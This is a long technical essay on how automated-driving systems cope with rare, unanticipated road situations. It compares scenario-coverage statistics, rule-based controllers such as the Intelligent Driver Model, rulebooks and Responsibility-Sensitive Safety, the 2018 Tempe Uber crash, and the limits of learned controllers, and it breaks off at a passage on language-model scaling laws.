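*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) treats each type of scenario, such as a lane change or a cut-in, as a sticker to be collected. It adds a hypothetical undiscovered type with a chosen probability, then simulates random draws until every type has turned up. If the undiscovered type has a probability of 1 in 1,000, 95% confidence of having seen every type requires 2,991 samples for a list of 15 motorway types and 3,001 for a list of 45.

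The two answers are so close because the hypothetical type is the rarest and therefore determines the waiting time. The chance of missing a type with probability p in S samples is (1 − p)^S, which falls to 5% when S is about 3/p. In another of their examples, 50,000 samples are enough to say with 99% confidence that no missing type has a probability of 1 in 10,000 or more. Lowering that threshold to 1 in 100,000 would take about 513,000 samples.

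Three of the paper's four distributions are invented, and it warns that these could be far from reality. It also points out that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains.

A larger limitation for safety is that the test bounds how often each missing type can occur, but not how often all the missing types occur together. After 10 million miles, fleet B's engineers could say with great confidence that no missing type occurs as often as once per million miles. They would be right, but the 99,900 missing types together would still produce a surprise every 100,100 miles.

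Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, ran the same test on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They cut the recordings into three-second scenes and trained a neural network to sort them into categories. With a hypothetical new category at 1 in 1,000 and 95% confidence, the number of scenes they needed depended heavily on how finely they sorted:

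| Categories | Scenes needed |
|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 |
| 128 | 29,986 |
| 253 | 35,773 |

The training set had 9,841 scenes. That is more than enough for a complete set if the scenes are sorted into 64 categories, but only about a third of the number needed with 128, even though the traffic is the same. Finer sorting creates known categories that are very rare, and most of the time is spent waiting for examples of them.

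Roßberg and colleagues call the figures approximations because they ran 100,000 simulations, but their formula required trillions. They also balanced the data so that staying in lane, changing left and changing right were about equally common, which means the category frequencies differ from those on the motorway. Each scene includes only the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles, so a mattress in the lane could not form its own category.

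Other researchers first list the possible kinds of scenario, then measure how many appear in their data. In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023), 113,767 segments of simulated driving covered 26% of the possible classes and left 3,702 unseen, though some of those may be impossible or harmless. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) reports that more than 200,000 scenarios from the highD dataset, in ten categories, could reach 100% coverage under certain conditions. But full coverage of a list isn't evidence that the list is complete. Roßberg and colleagues object that methods based on predefined tags can't detect a scenario that the tags don't describe.

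This leaves a gap in the main safety standard for such failures, ISO 21448, which covers hazards in systems where no part is broken. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard requires developers to judge whether the likelihood of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario is "sufficiently small". The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but sets no numerical threshold. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that with a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown hazards to be confident may cost more than any developer can afford.

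### How rare is rare?

Waymo has published one of the few direct counts of rare situations. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for difficult situations such as construction zones, cut-ins, animals and furniture on the road. Their automatic filter kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers rejected about 70% of these, which left roughly 0.03% of the total, or one mile in 3,000.

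By that measure, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year covers about four long-tail miles. Although rare in a data set, these situations are familiar to most drivers and far more common than anything in fleet B. The filter also relied on labels from Waymo's own perception and prediction software, so it could find unusual cases of things the software already labelled but would tend to miss objects the software had overlooked. The count therefore shows that long-tail miles are a tiny share of driving, but not how heavy the tail is beyond the situations the filter could find.

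Rare failures are hard to measure even when engineers know exactly what they are looking for. Estimating a failure rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 failures, so a failure that happens once per million miles requires about 100 million miles of driving. Those 100 failures also differ in weather, road layout, speed and other factors that might have mattered. Twenty yes-or-no factors allow about a million combinations, of which 100 failures can cover at most 100.

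Researchers call this compounding the "curse of rarity", after the "curse of dimensionality", the rapid growth in combinations as attributes are added. The curse of rarity affects perception, prediction, planning and testing, and it leaves a learned controller with few useful examples in its training data.

### The road adds new kinds

The example of the two fleets assumes that the roads never change. When an operator enters a new city, the distribution of situations changes, so a Good-Turing estimate from one city doesn't apply to the next. Hauer and colleagues contrast European city centres, where bicycles often have their own lanes, with the mixed traffic of Indian cities. Koopman lists local habits that a car would have to learn, including residents' use of chairs to reserve parking spaces and the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns across oncoming traffic just as the light goes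 green.

New kinds of road users, such as e-scooters, also create new situations in a city the operator already knows. No amount of driving there before e-scooters arrived would have included an encounter with one.

A larger fleet meets more surprises even if the rate per mile stays constant. If Waymo goes from 4,000 cars to 20,000 and each drives as much as before, it will meet five times as many surprises per day. Growth also creates new situations, such as one incident blocking many robotaxis that all need help at once. Koopman warns operators to plan remote-assistance staffing for such surges.

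The unanticipated situations a car meets also depend partly on its software, so an update can add new ones while it removes old ones. Hauer and colleagues describe a test in which one version of the software changes lanes too close to another vehicle. A second version keeps a larger distance and never attempts the manoeuvre, so the test that exposed the first version's fault reveals very little about the second.

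### Can anyone list the tail?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, writing for the driving-technology company Mobileye, agree with Koopman that rare scenarios together dominate the safety risk and that simply collecting more data is too slow. But they think the tail is "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools", because the scenarios in it can be grouped by meaning.

Their tool, an AI agent called Meteor, examines a failure of the current driving model and proposes a cause in words. In one example, the model seems to need a visible head, torso and legs before it recognises a person. Meteor then searches millions of hours of indexed driving for phrases such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood". If the model does clearly worse on the matching footage than on average, Meteor accepts the explanation and sends those examples for training. If there isn't enough real footage,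 a generative model produces more examples.

Suppose fleet B's 100,000 kinds fall into 100 classes of 1,000 kinds each, and one fix deals with a whole class. Each class appears once per 10 million miles, while each kind appears once per 10 billion. After 50 million miles the engineers have seen more than 99% of the classes, and the fleet meets a surprise about once per 15 million miles. Under the rule that one fix defines one kind, B has only 100 kinds and is a slower version of A.

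Koopman and Mobileye disagree mostly about how far a fix generalises. Koopman holds that edge cases are effectively infinite, largely because so many depend on combinations of ordinary things. For example, a search engine groups a stop sign on a post with one in a worker's hand, but a car must respond to them differently. He thinks developers need to catch only enough cases to make the remaining risk tolerable, and he expects even that to take at least a decade.

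Meteor has a weakness with the rarest situations. It starts from failures in data that Mobileye already holds, and it treats a failure as reproducible only if it can name a scenario that explains it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua have a good reason for this filter, since training on mislabelled images and camera artefacts would make the model worse. But most of the situations fleet B meets have appeared exactly once, and a real hazard that has appeared once and that the agent can't explain looks much like an artefact.

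A developer could settle much of the dispute by freezing its software and its list of classes, then driving in a city it has not used. An outside reviewer would count the surprises that fit no class and those that fit a class the developer believed it had fixed. Both counts matter because any surprise would fit a vague enough list. The eleven categories in Waymo's data set, for example, include "Others". If rare situations can be listed by meaning, both rates should fall steeply as the list grows from one trial to the next. If Koopman is right, they will level off while still too high. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua illustrate their case with scenes such as an aeroplane on the road, but they don't report how many classes Meteor has found or how often the model still fails within them.

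## What does a rule-based controller do when no rule fits?

A rule-based controller usually can't detect that no rule fits. It applies whatever rule its inputs trigger, continues what it was doing, or falls back on a default that engineers chose in advance, usually stopping. This can work well in new situations because a broad rule can cover things its writers never thought of. For example, a car that keeps its distance from anything solid can avoid a kind of object it has never encountered. How well this works depends on the form of the rules.

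### States and transitions

The simplest rule-based controller is a state machine, a list of modes with conditions for switching between them. For a stop sign, the modes might be "approach", "wait" and "go". The car switches from "approach" to "wait" when it has stopped at the line, and from "wait" to "go" when the junction is clear. An engineer can draw the whole machine on a page and check every transition between modes.

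If no condition for leaving a mode is true, the car stays in that mode. A controller that leaves "wait at red" only when the light turns green will wait forever at a signal stuck on red. The engineer can add a time limit, after which the car treats the signal as broken, but at roadworks the car may then drive through a working red light that lasts longer than the limit. The controller can also leave a mode too easily. For example, when a road worker is holding the stop sign, the car still goes once the junction is clear.

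### Following the car ahead

Car-following models replace the modes with a formula for acceleration. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2008), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used one called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. Engineers also use it to drive cars in simulation, for example inside PDM, a rule-based planner that researchers run on benchmarks. The model is:

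acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2√(a·b))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed it would choose on an empty road, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and Δv the speed at which that gap is closing. The desired gap, s*, consists of a standing gap s₀, a distance that grows with speed according to a time gap T in seconds, and a term for closing speed. The constants a and b are the car's maximum acceleration and its comfortable braking rate, and Treiber and colleagues set δ to 4.

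On an empty road, s is very large, the last term in the bracket vanishes, and the car accelerates towards v₀. In dense traffic at a steady speed, it settles at a gap of about s₀ + v·T. When it approaches a stationary obstacle, the closing-speed term dominates. Stopping just in time takes a constant deceleration of v²/(2s), and the IDM brakes at roughly (v²/(2s))²/b. At 20 m/s with b = 2 m/s², a car 200 m from the obstacle needs to brake at 1 m/s² but brakes at 0.5 m/s². At 100 m, both figures are 2 m/s², and at 50 m the car needs 4 m/s² and brakes at 8 m/s².

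Treiber and colleagues say this behaviour makes the model collision-free. That is true of the equation, which has no upper limit on braking. If the obstacle first appears at 25 m, the formula gives a deceleration of 32 m/s², about three times what tyres can deliver.

The Intelligent Driver Model's (IDM's) only inputs about the object ahead are the gap and the closing speed, so it works equally well for a bus, a tractor or a mattress. But separate software has to select which object counts as the one ahead. If that software leaves out a cyclist who is half in the lane, the IDM treats the road as empty and accelerates.

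### Scoring paths and ranking rules

A planner that also steers usually scores many candidate paths with a cost function, often a weighted sum of penalties, and picks the one with the lowest total. It always produces a path, because some candidate always has the lowest total.

The weights cause most of the trouble. Suppose the penalty is 50 points for crossing a solid line and 1 point for each second of waiting. A car stuck behind a broken-down truck will wait 50 seconds and then sensibly drive round it. But with the same weights, it will also drive round a queue at a slow red light.

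*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method, developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars, that ranks rules instead of weighing them. Each rule gives every outcome a violation score, where zero means full compliance. With a complete ranking, the planner compares paths on the most important rule and uses each lower rule only to break ties. Engineers can leave some rules unranked at first and settle their order later.

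The planner uses the scores to choose how to break a rule when it has to. If a 45 km/h speed limit had only a yes-or-no penalty, a car that had to exceed it would get the same penalty however fast it went. Censi and colleagues therefore score the time spent above the limit, and optionally multiply it by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they score the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that can't avoid the collision still slows as much as possible. Their system rules out no outcome completely, so the planner can still pick the least terrible option when every option is terrible.

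A planner that can never cross a solid line may get stuck behind a truck. A rulebook can prevent this by ranking "don't stay blocked" above "stay in your lane". Censi and colleagues tested two rulebooks with a stationary vehicle as the obstacle, and both ranked avoiding blockage first. The planner squeezed past within its lane when lane-keeping ranked second, but crossed the line to leave more room when clearance from the obstacle ranked second.

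In another experiment by Censi and colleagues, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, while the car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s². It needed about 13 m to stop, so it was going to hit something. With one rule for all collisions, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to slow down. When avoiding collisions that would be its own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by another driver, it kept the car in its lane, where the impact was faster. Such a ranking settles a moral question in advance for crashes that nobody has imagined in detail. Censi and colleagues think that regulators, rather than engineers, should set these priorities after public debate.

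Under a rulebook, outcomes are compared only on what the rules measure. If no rule covers wet concrete, a path across freshly laid concrete can get a violation score of zero, the best possible score.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, took a different approach at Mobileye. Their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) doesn't choose a path. It sets limits on what any planner may do, whether engineers wrote the planner or trained it. It formalises the duty of care in tort law, the obligation to take reasonable care when your actions could harm others, as five rules:

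1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on right of way when someone else fails to give it.
4. Take care where you can't see well.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

For the rule about the car in front, RSS defines a safe following distance by a worst case. The lead car suddenly brakes as hard as b_max. The rear car accelerates at a for the whole of its response time ρ, and then brakes at b_min or harder until it stops. If v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, the smallest safe gap is:

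d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The lead car brakes at 8 m/s², while the rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during its 0.5 s response time and then brakes at 4 m/s². The rear car covers 10 + 0.375 ≈ 10.4 m during the response time and reaches 21.5 m/s. It then needs 21.5²/8 ≈ 57.8 m to stop. The lead car stops in 20²/16 = 25 m. The safe gap is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 m.

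When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must make the "proper response" defined in RSS. For up to 0.5 s it may accelerate at no more than 3 m/s², and then it must brake at 4 m/s² or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that it never hits the lead car is by induction. While the gap is safe, the cars aren't touching. When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car still has exactly the distance it needs in the worst case, so the response prevents a collision. The whole drive is a sequence of such episodes, so it contains no collisions.

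The result depends on the numbers that go in:

| Change to the example | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| Lead car can brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| Own braking only 3 m/s² | 62 m |
| Response time of 1 s | 63 m |
| Lead car can stop dead | 68 m |
| Own braking at least 8 m/s² | 14 m |

If the rear car stays 43 m behind the lead car and the lead car brakes at 10 m/s², they could collide at about 6 m/s in the worst case. The lead car could also stop far more abruptly by hitting something. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the lead car brakes harder than assumed. They add that guarding against every possibility would mean treating all moving cars as stationary, which would bring traffic to a halt. They want regulators to set the assumed values.

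RSS extends the same reasoning to sideways movement, junctions and pedestrians. On a residential street, where people on foot have priority, a car has to be able to stop at least about 50 cm from someone standing in the road. On a road with a pavement, it can drive as if a person on the pavement won't suddenly run out. If the person does step out while the car is still at a safe distance, the car has to brake, regardless of who had priority.

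Hidden road users are harder to handle. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a car must allow for one in every spot it can't see, but it can assume that they won't behave "unreasonably", such as by driving far too fast out of a side street. Suppose a car swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle. Under RSS, the driver behind can assume that the swerving car had kept a safe distance from whatever was in front of it. If that assumption was wrong and there is no room to swerve, the driver behind could hit the stationary vehicle without being responsible under RSS.

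Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) guarantees that a car following its rules won't be to blame for a crash, and that nobody will crash if everyone follows them. It classes some rare situations as unreasonable and excludes them from the guarantee.

### One rule for objects nobody has listed

The rule "keep clear of any object" covers countless situations because it ignores most of the differences between them. In Ashby's table, braking gives the same acceptable outcome in a vast number of rows. The controller needs to know the object's position, size and movement, but not what the object is. RSS measures distances from every point on a vehicle, so it needs no separate rule for a car with an open door. A sofa, an aeroplane or a pedestrian with a disco ball would each take up space on the road that the car can avoid.

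The rule fails when the software doesn't detect the object, as with Koopman's leash across the gap. It can also fail when the software detects the object but misclassifies it, if other rules use the class to predict where the object will go.

A rule to brake for obstacles has unwritten exceptions. People drive through steam from a manhole and over a plastic bag. A car that treats both as solid will brake hard unnecessarily, and the driver behind may hit it. An engineer who adds an exception for bags has to be confident that the software can distinguish an empty bag from a full one.

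Sometimes two good rules conflict. RSS avoids many conflicts by calculating a separate limit for each nearby vehicle and obeying the strictest. This works because the basic responses only restrict the car's movement, so they can all apply at once. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show how a small change would break this. If a front car also had to speed up a little when another car approached fast from behind, a car caught between a fast-approaching car and a braking one would have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

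Finally, stopping may be dangerous, as on a railway crossing or in a fast motorway lane after a bend. The following-distance formula does not account for where the car stops. An engineer can write a rule against stopping on railway tracks, but then has to decide what the car should do when the road beyond the tracks is blocked.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 20 m/s (45 mph), with a human operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what the software did in the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*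 (2019).

The software sorted objects into vehicles, bicycles, pedestrians and "other". It then predicted each object's path from its past movement and a typical goal for its class. For example, it generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along that lane. The software assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks, though it could predict a crossing from their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

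| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
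| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the evidence that she was walking across the road. The assumption about crosswalks was a design weakness, but it never applied to her directly because the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

The software planned a path round her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later steering round her was no longer possible and its emergency rules applied. Uber defined an emergency as any situation requiring braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. The software then held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took control, because Uber was worried about violent braking for false alarms. It didn't alert the operator when this second began. Afterwards it would brake as hard as its limits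 allowed only if that could prevent the crash altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, which it began to do 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

A car travelling at 20 m/s needs about 42 m to stop within Uber's braking limits. The Uber car was 74 m from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. A controller that had tracked a solid object moving towards the car's lane, whatever it was, would have had room to stop.

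The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Volvo had fitted the car with automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it during automated driving.

Pedestrians weren't rare on that stretch of road. The city later counted 66 there in a day, although a nearby concert had probably raised the number. The NTSB also described the risk from the software's limitations as "anticipated" and faulted Uber for not managing it.

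Uber then changed the rules so that the software kept an object's history when its class changed and could brake to reduce the severity of a crash it couldn't prevent. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This was Uber's own claim, and its engineers already knew the crash in detail.

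### Repairing one rule among many

The Tempe repairs illustrate a strong argument for written rules. Investigators could name the rules that had contributed to the crash, and engineers could change them individually. *Mobileye's Mathematical Approach is the Key to the Autonomous Vehicle Revolution* (Kabir, 2019) reports an interview with the newspaper Calcalist in which Shalev-Shwartz made a similar argument. He said that a neural network is right only on average, while people can examine and understand a formula.

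A formula can also support a proof. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports using the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel. It then translates the verified model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof. However, *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that RSS describes motion with equations but doesn't state its rules in a formal logic, so nobody can derive what the rules jointly imply. It proposes a logic of obligations and permissions for stating them.

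Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), in *Autonomous decisions*, argue that there is no sense in learning what you can calculate, and note that ChatGPT handles long multiplication by writing a short program. Mobileye sells systems built this way, but the argument is sound for quantities such as braking distance. It applies less well to the inputs. The RSS formula is exact, but it uses a gap and speeds that come from sensors and trained models, which are right only on average. A proof about the formula therefore doesn't cover a pedestrian whom the perception software misses.

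The main argument against rules is that exceptions multiply. Shalev-Shwartz told Kabir that even the rule against hitting someone from behind needs an exception for when the driver in front reverses into you. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in nuTonomy's working software. They estimated that full coverage of the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Fifteen rules form 105 pairs that might conflict, and 200 form 19,900. They suggest sorting the rules into about a dozen ranked groups, which reduces the work but leaves conflicts within each group.

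Adding a rule to fix one case can also reverse choices that the rulebook already made correctly, which is why Censi and colleagues call it "potentially destructive". They can generally guarantee that those choices will stay the same only if the new rule is ranked last. A rule that fixes a safety fault usually has to rank near the top, so engineers have to recheck the old cases after adding one.

Supporters of end-to-end driving also criticize "glue code", the hand-written software that connects the parts of a system, because careless engineers can put bugs in it. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz reply that the bugs move into the code that prepares the training data, where they may be harder to find. But they accept that a hand-designed description of the scene may omit things that matter. They cite Waymo as evidence that these omissions can be small enough for safe driving, and suggest adding a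 subsystem that bypasses the description and works more directly from the sensor data.

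## What does a learned controller do with a situation missing from its training data?

A learned controller produces a path for any input. It is a network of arithmetic operations whose parameters (adjustable numbers) are set during training, and it applies the same calculation to a flooded road as to an empty street. That calculation has no equivalent of a rule-based system finding that no rule fits. The quality of the path depends on how well the patterns in the training examples apply to the new scene.

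### Copying human drivers

In imitation learning, engineers record what human drivers saw and did, then adjust a neural network's parameters until its output is close to the human's choice. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats every recorded moment as a separate example, even though a car's position depends on how it steered a second ago. If the car drifts 30 cm towards the kerb, the network has few examples of steering back, because good drivers rarely drift like this. Its next output is therefore less reliable, and the car may drift to positions with even fewer examples, so a learned controller can create its own unanticipated situations even on an ordinary road.

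Ross and Bagnell derived a bound on this effect in 2010, which *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates. Suppose a drive consists of H decisions, and the network makes a wrong one with probability ε in the states a human driver would visit. In the worst case the car never recovers from its first mistake, so a mistake at step t spoils all the remaining H − t + 1 steps. Adding these up gives:

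ε × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = ε·H(H + 1)/2

The upper bound on the expected number of spoiled steps grows with the square of H, the number of decisions, though the total can never exceed H. At ten decisions a second, 30 seconds of driving contains 300 decisions. If ε, the chance of a mistake at each decision, is 1 in 100,000, the bound is about 0.45 spoiled steps for 30 seconds and 1.8 for a full minute. If the car recovered immediately after every mistake, the figures would be 0.003 and 0.006.

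This calculation is pessimistic because real cars often recover. It can also be too optimistic, because steering is continuous and a network is nearly always slightly wrong. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some simple-looking tasks the resulting error can grow exponentially with H.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the standard remedy, DAgger, short for "data aggregation". Engineers let the network drive, ask an expert for the right action in the states it reached, add those answers to the data and train again. This supplies the missing examples of recovery, but it helps much less with a rare hazard that the car doesn't encounter during data collection.

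### Practice in simulation

In reinforcement learning, the network drives in a simulator, and training adjusts its parameters to raise a score called the reward. Training includes the situations that result from the network's own mistakes, so the network can learn to recover from them. It can also learn manoeuvres that don't appear in recordings of human driving.

*DriveZero* (2026) reports a controller trained this way that scored 95.8 on navtest, a benchmark built from recorded driving, when given the exact positions of everything around it. The human drivers in the recordings scored 94.8, and the rule-based planner PDM scored 89.1. A version that used cameras reached 95.3 after its developers added simulated scenes that differed from the recordings. But the benchmark covers only a few seconds of driving at a time, and outscoring the human drivers means only that the network's paths rate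 higher under the scoring formula.

Engineers still have to write the reward, which brings back the difficulties of cost functions. If neither the simulator nor the reward includes wet concrete, the network has no reason to avoid it. But simulation can create new difficulties from familiar parts. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), simulated vehicles earn rewards for making their neighbours' controllers less certain, which produces awkward encounters that no engineer scripted. This training creates new interactions between vehicles, but it doesn't add a fallen mattress or a worker with a sign to the simulation.

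### Between the examples and beyond them

A network that has learned to brake for pedestrians 10 and 20 metres away will probably brake sensibly for one at 15. This interpolation lets learned controllers handle many situations that don't exactly match any training example. It fails when the right response isn't a blend of the responses to similar examples, or when the new input is very different from every example.

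In *WZPlanner* (2026), a network's score for finding lanes in simulated roadworks fell from 0.97 in familiar towns to 0.50 in unfamiliar ones. The score accounts for both missed and false lanes, and most of the errors were missed lanes. When the network did find a lane, its average position error rose only from 8 to 20 cm. Lanes are an ordinary road feature, so the network had presumably learned something about the layout of its training towns as well as about lanes.

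A network can also learn the wrong cue. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of one that decides whether to stop or go at a traffic light based on what the surrounding drivers do. This works in most recordings because the other drivers are obeying the same light. It fails when the car is first in the queue or when a neighbour runs a red light. More recordings of ordinary traffic won't expose the shortcut, because the cue nearly always matches the light in them, so engineers need examples in which it doesn't.

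### Recognising an unfamiliar input

A car could slow down or ask for help if it could tell that an input was unfamiliar, but Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in these cases. One reason is that many perception networks divide 100% of their confidence among a fixed list of classes, with no option for "none of these". *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a network that classifies an armchair on the road as part of the road surface, so the obstacle never reaches the planner.

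One detector for unfamiliar objects was trained on recorded lidar scans in which random bumps had been added to the road surface and labelled as unknown. It was then tested on scans with real hazards, including buckets, chairs and surfboards. Its average precision, which measures how well it ranks hazardous points above ordinary ones, was 61%, compared with about 5% for the best earlier method.

The results for whole objects are less encouraging. The new detector found 26% of them, the same share as MaxLogit, a much simpler, older method. However, the published scores imply that about 40% of the new detector's alarms were real objects, compared with about 1% of MaxLogit's. A car could act on the new detector's alarms without braking constantly, but it would still miss about three in four objects.

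Another approach is to run a network several times with random parts switched off and measure how much its outputs disagree. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* tests this in 113,000 simulated episodes on maps the network had not trained on. The network failed in 1.0% of episodes in the tenth with the least disagreement and 15.0% in the tenth with the most. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning signal, but if a car asked for help in every episode in the most uncertain tenth, 85% of its requests would be unnecessary.

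Li and colleagues tried the same technique on their road hazards, and it found about 2% of the objects. The two tasks differ too much to compare directly, but the results suggest that disagreement is better at identifying hard versions of familiar situations than unfamiliar things.

A learned system can also miss unfamiliar situations because it discards low-confidence detections. In one unfamiliar town, *WZPlanner* found few work zones because it ignored detections below a confidence of 0.30, a threshold that came from familiar towns. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 raised its work-zone score from 0.08 to 0.36 without retraining, so the network had already picked up useful evidence.

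A detector also has to be fast. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats detection as spotting a change in the size of the car's prediction errors. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but delays real ones, and a car moving at 20 m/s travels 20 metres during each second of delay.

### Why a few examples of a rare case may not be enough

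A rare situation may be hard to learn even when the training data includes it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that the amount of training needed grows with the square of a situation's rarity.

One analysis uses a small artificial network. 90% of the training examples show one common situation with two equally correct answers, and each example records one of the two at random. Similarly, a real driver behind a parked van might either pass it or wait. The other 10% cover many rare situations with one correct answer each. The network trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes an example and nudges the parameters towards its recorded answer.

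Take one rare situation that makes up a share p of the examples, and the direction in which the parameters must move to learn it:

1. In T training steps the situation appears about pT times. Each appearance pushes the same way, so the signal is about pT.
2. The common examples push at random, because their recorded answers are coin tosses. Random pushes mostly cancel, but T of them leave a remainder of about √T.
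3. If the inputs have d dimensions, only about 1/√d of each random push lies along the direction that matters. The noise is therefore about √(T/d).
4. The signal-to-noise ratio is pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td).
5. Reliable learning needs a ratio of at least about 1, so T must be at least about 1/(d·p²).

With d = 100, a situation that makes up 1 in 10,000 examples needs about a million steps, during which it appears 100 times. One that is ten times rarer needs 100 million steps, because it must appear 1,000 times and the average wait between appearances is ten times longer.

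If the rare situations follow a Zipf distribution with exponent β, this result gives a learning curve. After T steps the network has learned the situations with probability p above roughly 1/√(Td). The error is the combined probability of the rest, and it falls as T^(−(β−1)/(2β)). For β = 1.25 this is T^(−0.1), so halving the error takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much data.

In other theories, the error falls faster as the data grow. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) assumes that the data contain no noise and that a learner needs to see each case only once, so the error falls as T^(−(β−1)/β). In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025), the data needed to learn a pattern likewise grow as 1/p instead of 1/p². For β = 1.25, the error then falls as T^(−0.2), so halving it takes 32 times as much data, the same factor as for finding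 new kinds of situation by driving.

| β | Data to halve the error if need grows as 1/p | Data to halve it if need grows as 1/p² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 32 times | 1,024 times |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 64 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 16 times |

### How far the derivation reaches

Even in the artificial network, the square law doesn't apply to every rare situation. The network has to see a situation at least once, which takes about 1/p steps. The noise requirement, 1/(d·p²), exceeds this only when p is smaller than 1/d. If d is a million, learning a situation that makes up 1 in 10,000 examples is limited by how often it appears, not by noise. Nobody has established what value of d would represent a real driving network.

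The noise estimate also assumes that common examples keep disturbing the parameters for rare ones. In the ideal network that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct, the units that handle rare examples switch off when a common example appears, so common examples don't change their parameters. The noise therefore matters before the network reaches that state, and the derivation doesn't show how long that takes. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks would do even worse.

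The choice of training method also matters. The derivation concerns plain SGD, but Waymo's scaling study, for example, used AdamW, a variant of Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) finds that SGD is slow when rare classes make up much of the data, and that Adam consistently does better. It also proves, for a simple data set, that a simplified relative of Adam learns rare and common classes at the same speed. The slowness studied there has a different cause from label noise, but the results show that a limit on SGD doesn't necessarily apply to other training methods.

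Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it sells systems that combine trained components with written rules and competes with companies that favour end-to-end learning. That is a reason to check the empirical claim that supports the conclusion, though it doesn't make the mathematics wrong.

### Where the exponent of 0.1 comes from

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that "the Chinchilla law" for language models has an exponent below 0.1. The Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), actually fits this formula for the loss, a measure of prediction error, with N parameters and D tokens (pieces of text):

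L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

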